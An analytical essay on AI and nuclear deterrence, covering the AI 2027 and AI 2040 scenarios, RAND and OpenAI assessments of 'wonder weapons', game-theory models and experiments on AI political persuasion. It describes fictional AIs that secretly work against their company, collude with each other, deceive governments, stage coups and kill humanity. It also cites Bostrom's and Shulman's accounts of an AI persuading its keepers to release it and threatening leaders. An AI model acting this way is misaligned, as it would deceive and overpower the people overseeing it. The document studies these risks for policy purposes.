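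In the story, an American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent use AI to speed up AI research. By August 2027 OpenBrain is two months ahead. That autumn it finds evidence that its best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company first builds a safer AI, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and the United States ends up dominating a peaceful world.

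### Where nuclear weapons enter the story

| Date in the story | Who raises the subject | What they say | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | American defence officials | AI might undermine nuclear deterrence | A fear |
| August 2027 | American diplomats | If it did, could the two countries avoid nuclear war? | A question |
| December 2027 (race) | The narrator | The AI delays a coup partly because humans have nuclear weapons | A fact in the story |
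| 2028 (race) | OpenBrain's AI | China is developing an "AI-assisted nuclear first strike" | A claim by a dishonest AI |
| 2028 (race) | The narrator | Underwater drones could follow and destroy missile submarines | An idea for a weapon |
| 2029 (race) | The narrator | Both sides have new interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept | A fact in the story |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | OpenBrain's AI | Trying to crush China could start a nuclear war, and China is already making vague threats | A warning |
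| February 2028 (slowdown) | The president | If war comes, the two sides can probably make a deal before it goes nuclear | A hope |

No character in the story declares that deterrence has failed. In August 2027 the officials also ask whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough for cyberattacks to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but their lead is only two months. The US government considers an arms control treaty, decides it would rather extend its lead, and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres.

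Underwater drones are the most specific disarming weapon in *AI 2027*, and they appear only in a note. They would find enemy submarines, follow them, and attack them all at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues guess that this might take a few thousand drones. China had six ballistic missile submarines in 2026, so even 2,000 drones would be more than 300 per submarine. Large numbers would help with the search, but the note does not cover how a drone would detect a quiet submarine, keep up with it for months, or receive an attack order through seawater.

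The same note suggests small attack drones that spies could smuggle into a country and launch at military bases from a few kilometres away. Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russia's bomber bases lends this idea some support, although most of the bombers survived. Neither kind of drone looks like much of a threat to missiles in hardened silos, which make up most of China's intercontinental launchers.

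Kokotajlo and colleagues list these drones among ideas for resisting China's new weapons. But the ability to sink all of a rival's submarines at once is useful mainly for a first strike, so China would have good reason to see the drones as a threat.

By this point in the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. Each warns its own government about the other country's weapons, and the American generals respond by giving AI more control over their forces. The story leaves open whether China was really preparing a first strike, but the generals only have to believe it was. Similarly, in the argument of Hendrycks and colleagues, a government only has to believe that a rival's project is dangerous.

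### What becomes of the arsenals

In the race ending of AI 2027, neither country clearly wins the arms race. The robot economy doubles in less than a year. Even if it doubled every six months and both countries followed the same path, a three-month lead would make the leader's output only about 40 percent larger. In 2029 the two countries' AIs arrange a peace deal that replaces both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. The deal ends the arms build-up, but AI 2027 does not say whether anyone dismantles existing warheads.

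In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the survivors, including "sailors on submarines", whom Bostrom's takeover scenario left out. By then the robot economy covers large parts of the ocean, which would presumably make submarines easier to find. *AI 2027* does not say whether any crew tries to fire its missiles. A crew that tried would have trouble choosing a target, since the enemy's factories are all over the world.

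Earlier in this ending, human nuclear weapons help deter the AI. In December 2027 it could plausibly seize power, but it waits, partly because people with nuclear weapons might stop it permanently or delay it for a long time. It is willing to wait because it cares more about succeeding than about succeeding soon. The deterrence lasts only until the AI has gained people's trust and built its own industry.

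The slowdown ending comes closer to a nuclear war between states. By December 2027 the American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. (Here Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to *Superintelligence Strategy*.) In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI offers the president three options: hold back and let China overtake, race to overpower China, or make a deal. He chooses to race, and the gamble works because China never attacks.

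The two AIs then negotiate a treaty in July 2028. The Chinese AI has its own goals and does not care what happens to China, so it secretly agrees to let the American AI overthrow the Chinese government in return for a larger share of the resources in space. The public version of the treaty gives both countries almost everything they want. In 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup with the help of drones, while the government's own AI systems sabotage its response. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

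In this scenario, the United States gains a usable advantage by removing the Chinese government that would order a launch, which is an example of the political route. It does not destroy China's missiles or become invulnerable to them. This approach depends on China having already integrated a disloyal AI into its armed forces. It works less well for Russia, which is far behind in AI in the story and hints at "strategic countermeasures" in 2028. A country with less advanced AI might also have kept more people in its chain of command. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain why Russia, with thousands of warheads, would accept American control, or who commands China's missiles during the coup.

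### The strike that no president orders

In both endings, the AIs reach a settlement before either government tries to disarm the other. The president takes a chance on China's restraint, but never has to risk American cities by relying on a weapon that nobody could fully test. Nikita Lalwani raised the problem of trusting such a capability on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, but a president would probably not believe this.

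That decision would depend partly on how reliably the underwater drones could track submarines. Suppose that at any moment they have a 95 percent chance of locating each Chinese submarine. If the chances are independent, there is a 26 percent chance that the location of at least one of the six is unknown. For Russia's 13 submarines, the chance is 49 percent. The AI could tell the president which submarines it thought it was following, but the president would also need to know how often it had followed a decoy or lost contact without noticing. A version of the story with a disarming strike would have to account for these uncertainties.

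In a much shorter story, *Please don't win the AI race*, the United States threatens China with a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless it stops developing AI, because China is ahead. Congress reluctantly agrees that risking nuclear war is better than living under "totalitarian AI". The story assumes that nuclear threats still work before superintelligence arrives, and that the country falling behind is most likely to make them. In *AI 2027*, China is in a similar position but makes only vague threats, and the American president's gamble depends on China going no further.

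### AI 2040: keeping deterrence by agreement

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both are complying. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo described four principles to Rodriguez and Cox. The first is to buy time by keeping AI research at a more normal pace. The second is to make that research completely transparent, and the third is to spread AI widely so that other companies and countries can catch up. The last is to make the progress reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, the data centres built under it are destroyed.

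None of these principles makes a missile or submarine harder to destroy. If nuclear deterrence survives under Plan A, it will be because the two countries have agreed not to let either race ahead to superintelligence. A government can therefore support the deal without deciding whether Aschenbrenner or his critics are right about nuclear weapons.

The agreement does not remove other dangers to deterrence. Under Plan A, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at a level where AI outperforms top human experts, and the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year. Some of them could work on finding submarines. If both countries could find each other's submarines, they would still be equal in AI, but each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. Preserving deterrence would probably require separate limits on weapons and sensors.

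Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has to work even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can inspect. China is behind, so an enforced tie would be better for it than continuing the race.

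The threat to destroy data centres would help to enforce the deal. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, discuss "mutually assured compute destruction" and why American data centres would end up in Mongolia. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement took this to mean that China could bomb them. An attack there would be less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation than an attack on American soil. This lowers the expected cost of sabotage, c in the earlier formula, and makes the threat more credible. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted data centres to stay vulnerable, and Plan A would make that vulnerability part of an agreement.

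Kokotajlo argues for destroying the data centres because a new race would otherwise start with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power and move even faster. But the factories would remain, and the AI Futures Project expects world output to grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. In the earlier interceptor example, the leader began by making 600 interceptors a year. With 200 times the industry, it could make 120,000 a year and have 600,000 in five years without growing further. Its rival could also build far more missiles, so deterrence might still hold, but the military balance would not return to where it was before the deal.

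### Objections to Plan A

In an online discussion of the announcement, one reader thought dismantling the whole supply chain for advanced chips would be safer. A co-author replied that this might be as good as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or better, but could make cheating more rewarding. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in a world full of advanced AI, but might gain much more in a world that had given up such AI.

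The reader was less worried about such a project, because it would still have to build robots and drones, which other countries would notice and bomb. The reader put the chance of spies discovering it at over 70 percent. Under Plan A, by contrast, a cheat with a smarter AI could move a few percent of the world's computing power out of reach of bombs and connect it to robots and drones that already existed. The author had said it was not obvious which plan would handle hidden projects better.

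Another reader argued that fear of AI would not stop countries from cheating. Countries that thought AI was very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power by secretly exceeding it. Kokotajlo's comparison with nuclear weapons partly answers this. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's own bombs are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, while its AIs are more likely than not to turn on it under current conditions. A government that believed this would have a reason not to cheat even if it was sure nobody would catch it, though its leaders might decide that their own AI was the exception.

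The plan does not present the deal as permanent either. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, this is the main reason it does not call for stopping AI development completely. The account's example is the collapse of the START nuclear treaties after about thirty years. The plan puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it did.

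### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario can reveal whether a sequence of events makes sense. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called this "scenario scrutiny" and said that many plans prove unworkable once someone works through what they would involve. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly uses five contrasting stories to test policies. It says the real future will probably include elements of each.

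This method tests only the steps that the authors work out. Kokotajlo and colleagues support their account of robot production with an appendix of comparisons and calculations, but give the submarine-hunting drones a single entry in a list. Their scenario is therefore much more informative about whether the drones could be mass-produced than about whether they would find submarines.

The slowdown ending may also be unlikely even if it is coherent, because it depends on five things: China does not attack in 2028, the Chinese AI is disloyal, the two AIs make a secret bargain, both governments accept the treaty, and the coup succeeds without a nuclear launch. If each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. American dominance is more likely than this particular story because it could come about in other ways, but estimating its probability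 would require considering other scenarios too, including those that end in nuclear war.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give no probability for any of the nuclear steps. They call much of the scenario guesswork and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario's pace of AI progress in 2027 was roughly their median guess, but they thought progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028, more than a year later than in the scenario.

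Kokotajlo has a good record of predicting AI. In a 2021 scenario, he anticipated AI that reasons step by step, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. That record is a reason to take the later scenario's account of the AI industry seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a drone can follow a submarine or how a president would behave in a nuclear crisis.

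## RAND and OpenAI assess wonder weapons (2025–2026)

RAND has studied nuclear war since the early Cold War, and Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* while working there. In 2018, a RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn treated superintelligence as an extreme case with "only limited relevance" for the future of nuclear warfare. In March 2025, a RAND vice president told senators that advanced AI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon. OpenAI published a paper on AI and the balance of power in February 2026. Neither the testimony nor the OpenAI paper estimates how likely such a weapon is.

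### A weapon for cyberspace

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described the "wonder weapon" in a RAND paper in February 2025. Mitre summarised the idea for a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He defined AGI as AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. His one example of a wonder weapon was an ability to exploit flaws in enemy computer systems well enough to allow a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

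The name comes from the "splendid first strike" of nuclear strategy, but the victim in Mitre's example would still have its nuclear missiles. It might use them if the cyberattack did enough damage. Hendrycks and colleagues would call the attacker's advantage subnuclear dominance. To prevent nuclear retaliation, the attacker would also have to disable launch systems that governments keep off outside networks, and attacking those systems could trigger a launch. According to the Modern War Institute, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

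Mitre called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and said it "might" lead to a wonder weapon. He also said the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than being first to a breakthrough. If so, a country that reached AGI first could lose its advantage to a rival that reached it later but adopted it faster. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US navy secretary, similarly calls the first mover's advantage from AI in cyber conflict "significant but perishable", presumably because rivals can use similar AI to find and repair their own flaws.

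Mitre also urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let military operators experiment with advanced AI. A government can hardly judge such a weapon without investigating it, but rivals may take the investigation as a sign that it intends to build one. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to be careful about claiming that they could or should develop AI "Wunderwaffen", the Nazi propaganda term for wonder weapons. Such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China that the United States may no longer have the money or industry to dominate. The Washington Times (2025) opened its report by saying that lawmakers needed to prepare for these weapons' "sudden emergence", and quoted Mitre's more cautious "might" only later.

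### Racing for a weapon that may not exist

A wonder weapon can affect what governments do even if nobody ever builds one. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to explore this for the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Their economies grow most if they cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. The made-up payoffs below show why, with the American payoff first in each cell.

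| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets one more point by sabotaging, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore sabotage and get 1 point each, when they would have had 3 each if neither had done so.

Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The finding about repeated play is surprising, because countries that expect to meet again can often keep each other cooperative by threatening to retaliate later. Suppose that each country in the example cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages forever. Let T be the payoff from sabotaging a cooperative rival, and δ the weight a country gives to the next round relative to the current one. Cooperation lasts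 if

**δ ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1)**

With T at 4, cooperation pays only if each country values the next round at least a third as much as this one. If the chance of a wonder weapon raises T to 10, that minimum rises to 78 percent. If the weapon left the loser permanently unable to retaliate, the winner would collect 10 in every later round, and cooperation would never pay.

In the last version of the model, both countries also face risks such as misuse or an AI that escapes control, and Root finds that these risks could make cooperation possible. Suppose any sabotage sets off a reckless race that lowers each country's payoff by D. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings T − D, so cooperating is better if D is greater than T − 3. D must therefore be above 1 without the wonder weapon and above 7 with it. The countries would still need some trust, because a country that expects sabotage does better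 to sabotage too.

Root's model shows what could follow if leaders believe in wonder weapons, but it assumes that such weapons are possible. If nuclear arsenals would survive, the loser could still deter the worst uses of a new weapon, and T should be lower. Whether submarines and missile silos would survive therefore affects whether two governments can cooperate on AI. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the same kind of game to the choice between racing to AGI and cooperating to manage its risks.

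RAND also ran an exercise in which participants advised the American government on a race to AGI with China. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, their views on the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether such an advantage would last. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, similarly argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

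### Riding out the transition

Mueller later helped develop a strategy that would not require settling the question. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it is dangerous to race for AGI in the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to prevent disaster whether AGI arrives quickly or slowly, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it absorbs the blow before retaliating. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

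Mueller's chapter describes how a government could protect its AI industry by defending, hardening or hiding its data centres, or by spreading the work among several sites, including some in allied countries. These measures are expensive, and the government has to pay for most of them in advance. An adversary can also look for whatever remains unprotected, such as the power supply or the researchers.

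This advice conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want data centres to stay vulnerable so that rivals can stop a bid for dominance. Protection makes sabotage less likely to work, so it should discourage a rival acting on a vague fear. But a rival convinced it will lose its nuclear deterrent might attack earlier, before the protection is ready, or use more force. Frelinger and Mueller's plan would be safer if the United States could also reassure its rivals that their arsenals would survive.

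RAND's work on future warfare gives some reason to think they would. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises American forces to use AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive adversaries, delegate decisions to junior commanders and withstand cyberattacks. Most of this advice would also help a country trying to protect its nuclear forces.

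ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of their examples, in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War, presumably Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. A force with three times as many drones therefore wins unless the other side's drones are more than nine times as effective. This supports Shulman's view that mass production would be decisive in a conventional war. It applies much less to nuclear war, because a country firing nuclear missiles needs only to get a few warheads past the other side's interceptors, not wear them down.

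### A century of undersea science in ten years

OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) describes a specific way AI could weaken deterrence. In its hypothetical scenario, by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so by 2040 the science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science would be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

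By those figures, the submarine would retire in about 2080. If AI multiplies the speed of research by f from 2030, the science will reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 in the year 2030 + 50/f.

| Speed of research | Level reached by 2040 | Year the science reaches the level expected for 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |
| 5 times | 2080 | 2040 |
| 2 times | 2050 | 2055 |

Even doubling the pace of progress would bring the level expected at the end of the submarine's life 25 years early. The scenario therefore doesn't depend on a tenfold speed-up, although a smaller one would give navies much longer to respond.

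Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates or capabilities. They interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom felt confident predicting AI's effects. Experts also disagree about how AI will affect scientific progress. Pruet and colleagues quote two AI researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI might slow science by making flawed theories useful for longer. Microsoft's chief executive, by contrast, wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, also a tenfold acceleration.

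The paper's most concrete route uses superconductors, which can make extremely sensitive detectors of the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull. Existing superconductors must be kept very cold, so one that worked at higher temperatures would make it easier to spread many detectors across the sea. In early 2026, AI was showing promise in the search for such materials but had produced no confirmed breakthrough. Detection would still be difficult because a hull's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance. A detector must be about 1,000 times as sensitive to work from ten times as far away, and it must also distinguish the signal from natural magnetic noise.

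Faster science would help submarine designers as well, but a hull stays in service for decades, while an attacker can keep replacing its sensors. The owner's best response may be to change what surrounds the submarine. The Modern War Institute essay suggests uncrewed underwater vehicles that adjust their signals to imitate a missile submarine. If each of China's six submarines had ten convincing decoys, an attacker would have 66 objects to follow. The 2,000 drones in the earlier example from *AI 2027* would then provide about 30 for each object instead of 333 for each submarine. The security researcher Andrew Lim suggests putting missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. The owners would probably have to build the submarines there, which would take years, and any enemy sensors that did get in would have a much smaller area to search than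 an ocean.

Deception could also leave both sides unsure who was ahead. According to the Modern War Institute essay, any decisive lead in finding or hiding weapons would probably be short and hard to recognise at the time. The essay says this uncertainty might discourage a leader from trying a first strike, or it might push both countries to build more weapons and spy more aggressively.

Much therefore depends on how suddenly the sensors improve. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual AI progress with progress in jumps. A country that is slowly falling behind has time to adapt and would probably lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a rival's next model might suddenly give it a decisive advantage, attacking early looks more attractive. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at others. A spike in undersea sensing would affect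 nuclear deterrence far more than a spike in writing software.

### Codebreaking and the launch order

In the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues also list cryptanalysis, or codebreaking, as a possible disruption, including attacks on both older encryption and the "post-quantum" methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They warn that an intruder who had broken a country's encryption could send it false messages, which might lead to misunderstanding and escalation. In February 2026 they considered it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of this kind.

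They are particularly concerned that AI's growing ability to advance mathematics and algorithms might threaten even post-quantum encryption. Organisations need many years to switch to new encryption, and in the meantime an adversary can store encrypted messages and wait for a way to read them. Old messages might still reveal how a nuclear command system works, even if its codes have since changed.

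Even a serious break in a rival's encryption would not necessarily prevent retaliation. An attacker who could read the rival's messages might learn where its forces were or how they planned to respond, and one who could also forge messages might send a false order to stand down. But the genuine launch order could still get through unless the attacker jammed it or destroyed the transmitters. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, suggests in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that governments could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and the sender uses each only once, an attacker can't calculate the next one and would have to steal the tables or corrupt somebody who had them.

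AI could break encryption more suddenly than it could make submarines easy to find. A model running in a data centre could find and check a mathematical weakness, but a new submarine detector has to work at sea, and somebody has to build enough of them.

### Limits on genius and speed

Some critics doubt that even a very intelligent AI could enable a safe first strike. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that competent opponents limit the value of genius by being unpredictable. If the crew of a missile truck picked one of 100 tunnels at random, an AI that knew everything about the crew's habits would still have only a 1 percent chance of guessing the right one.

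Random movement keeps an attacker from predicting where the truck will go, but a camera that records it entering a tunnel removes the need to predict, and an attacker with 100 accurate warheads can hit every tunnel. Aschenbrenner and Shulman rely on better sensors and greater numbers, so random movement answers only part of their case. Weisiger's historical example is more useful. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 succeeded partly because the French and British misjudged where the main attack would come. If they had moved forces to the Ardennes sooner, they could have surrounded the German army. Weisiger says that an AGI might have found the same plan, but that the plan would still have been a gamble.

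He also expects AI-enabled weapons to run into the problems drones have faced in Ukraine. Each side there has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and both need constant supplies because so much equipment gets destroyed. That seems right for a long conventional war, but a disarming strike would be over before the victim could invent a countermeasure. The victim would have to respond earlier, while the attacker was building and deploying its weapons.

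Weisiger thinks rational leaders would almost certainly not attempt a disarming strike if nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, missiles are easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful attack could do intolerable damage. All three conditions hold today. But writers who expect superintelligence to defeat deterrence claim that it would change one or both of the first two, so his conclusion doesn't refute them. It does show how much would have to change before a president could safely order such a strike.

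Fearon replies directly to Mitre and Predd. He thinks neither wonder weapons nor a shift in global power caused by economic growth is likely enough to justify an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack. The United States has a vastly larger economy and far more warheads than North Korea, yet it can't safely invade. He also complains that some arguments about AGI resemble Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. There is no point in discussing defences if an argument assumes that an AI can do anything physics allows.

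Fearon's most persuasive argument is that an attacker could not reliably know beforehand how likely a first strike was to succeed. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together against a real enemy. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance overall, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker could improve these odds by assigning several weapons to each target, and could survive some minor failures. But it would still have to estimate the odds from simulations, and Fearon argues that nobody could tell whether a superintelligence's simulations were accurate or badly misleading.

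Fearon is equally sceptical that a country could make itself invulnerable, because a perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. A threatened country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or place them on the seabed near ports. It would have to do this before a crisis, with some risk of discovery, theft or accident. Fearon concedes that countries trying to restore their deterrents this way would create new dangers.

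Fearon allows one exception. If an AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear command system, he is "not sure what could be done". Secure codes and hidden submarines would be little help if the AI already controlled the person with authority to use them.

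## Persuasion, subversion and political capture as the route

The brainwashing and blackmail that worried Fearon would leave a rival's missiles intact but change whether it fires them. An attacker could persuade or deceive the leader, turn the public or the elite against resistance, help a friendly faction take over the country, or make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war. AI could help with all of these, but researchers have mostly measured its ability to change ordinary people's political opinions.

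### Persuading or deceiving a leader

Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six superpowers an AI could have. He thought an AI with this power could talk its keepers into releasing it, recruit human supporters and persuade governments to adopt its plans.

Shulman gave Patel a more detailed account, although he was describing an AI that had escaped human control. He expected it to negotiate better than the best human politicians and to know far more about the other side, partly by stealing secrets. He thought it could also combine arguments with threats and rewards. For example, it might find out where a leader was and threaten to kill them that day, or offer a country that lagged in AI the technology to catch up.

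Patel compared this to Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing Southern segregationists that he was their ally and then, as president, did the opposite of what they expected. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could destroy a country's morale, Shulman said this was not "a magic weapon" and that people strongly resist persuasion. He thought it might tip the balance when combined with other methods.

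An attacker would have one good argument against retaliation. Once its missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody and may bring another attack on whatever is left. A rational, well-informed leader could accept this. But the argument has been available since the 1950s, and no government has risked its cities on a nuclear-armed enemy accepting it. AI would have to make the attacker confident, before striking, that the leader would not retaliate. The attacker might not be able to tell from what the leader said whether the leader had really been persuaded or was pretending.

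Deception might be easier than persuasion, because it does not require changing what a leader wants. A false report that the attack was an accident, or another country's doing, might delay retaliation while the attacker destroyed more of its target's missiles. But a leader who no longer trusts any reports might assume the worst and launch.

### What experiments have measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

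The average shift was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by finding a person's psychological weaknesses. However, the models had only information such as a participant's age, politics and stated opinions, whereas Shulman imagined an AI with stolen secrets.

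Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points. But two versions of the same model, GPT-4o, differed by 3.5 points because of later training, so a superintelligence might be much more persuasive than its size alone would suggest.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed people's opinions more than winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers or elite debaters did. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, were less persuasive than AI even though they chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

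| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

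In another of these experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the questions about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months. They no longer detected an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

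*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a larger effect for chatbots than for a human advocate (0.203 scale points versus 0.135). This comparison is weaker because the advocate appeared in a 30- to 60-second video, while the typical chatbot conversation had seven turns.

### From a stranger's opinion to a launch decision

Most research on AI persuasion has covered public policy and used American or British participants, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had agreed to take part and had little to lose by changing their minds. A leader under attack would know that an enemy was trying to influence the decision and could refuse to listen. The attacker might not be able to reach the leader at all.

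A leader would also have very little time. Conversations in the 2026 policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, about half the flight time of a land-based missile between the United States and Russia or China. A leader would probably spend those minutes with military advisers instead of reading long messages from the attacker.

The effects are also too small. If a leader were 90 percent likely to retaliate and persuasion reduced this by 26.5 percentage points, the largest of the estimates above, the leader would still be 63.5 percent likely to retaliate. The comparison is rough because agreement with a policy differs from the probability of an action, but an attacker would need a far larger effect to protect its cities from retaliation.

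An attacker could start persuading a leader years before an attack, but the effect of a single conversation mostly fades within months. Daily influence through an AI assistant the leader already trusted would work better. None of the experiments tested this, and they cannot show how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Such an assistant seems more dangerous than an enemy's arguments during an attack, because the leader might not realise that anyone was trying to persuade them.

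### Turning the public or the elite

Public opinion matters mostly before missiles are launched; afterward it matters little, because there is no time to consult voters. An attacker could try to convince a country's voters that defending an ally was not worth the risk, or its officials and generals that resistance was hopeless. A lasting two-point shift in opinion might decide a close election, but the new government would still have nuclear weapons and might use them if someone attacked the country itself.

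In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman worried that authoritarian governments might do something similar to their own officials. A ruling party could score officials on loyalty and use AI to raise the scores. The next generation of leaders might then sincerely believe the party's propaganda. That could make them harder for a foreign power to win over, but also worse at judging what an enemy would do in a crisis.

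Shulman also said that the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev, who thought the system was terrible in many ways, became its leader and would not use violence to hold it together. The country's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not prevent the collapse. The collapse is probably the best historical evidence that a nuclear power can lose its position through politics alone, but no foreign government controlled the process, and Russia kept its nuclear arsenal.

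### Helping a faction take over

A coup could install a leader who would never fire at the attacker, or who would give up the weapons. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that democracies avoid coups partly because the losers of an election expect fair treatment and another chance to win, and partly because soldiers may refuse to help overthrow the government. Replacing those soldiers with AI would remove that protection. He wanted military AI to refuse illegal orders and resist illegal reprogramming. Several political factions would have to agree on its rules and be able to check them.

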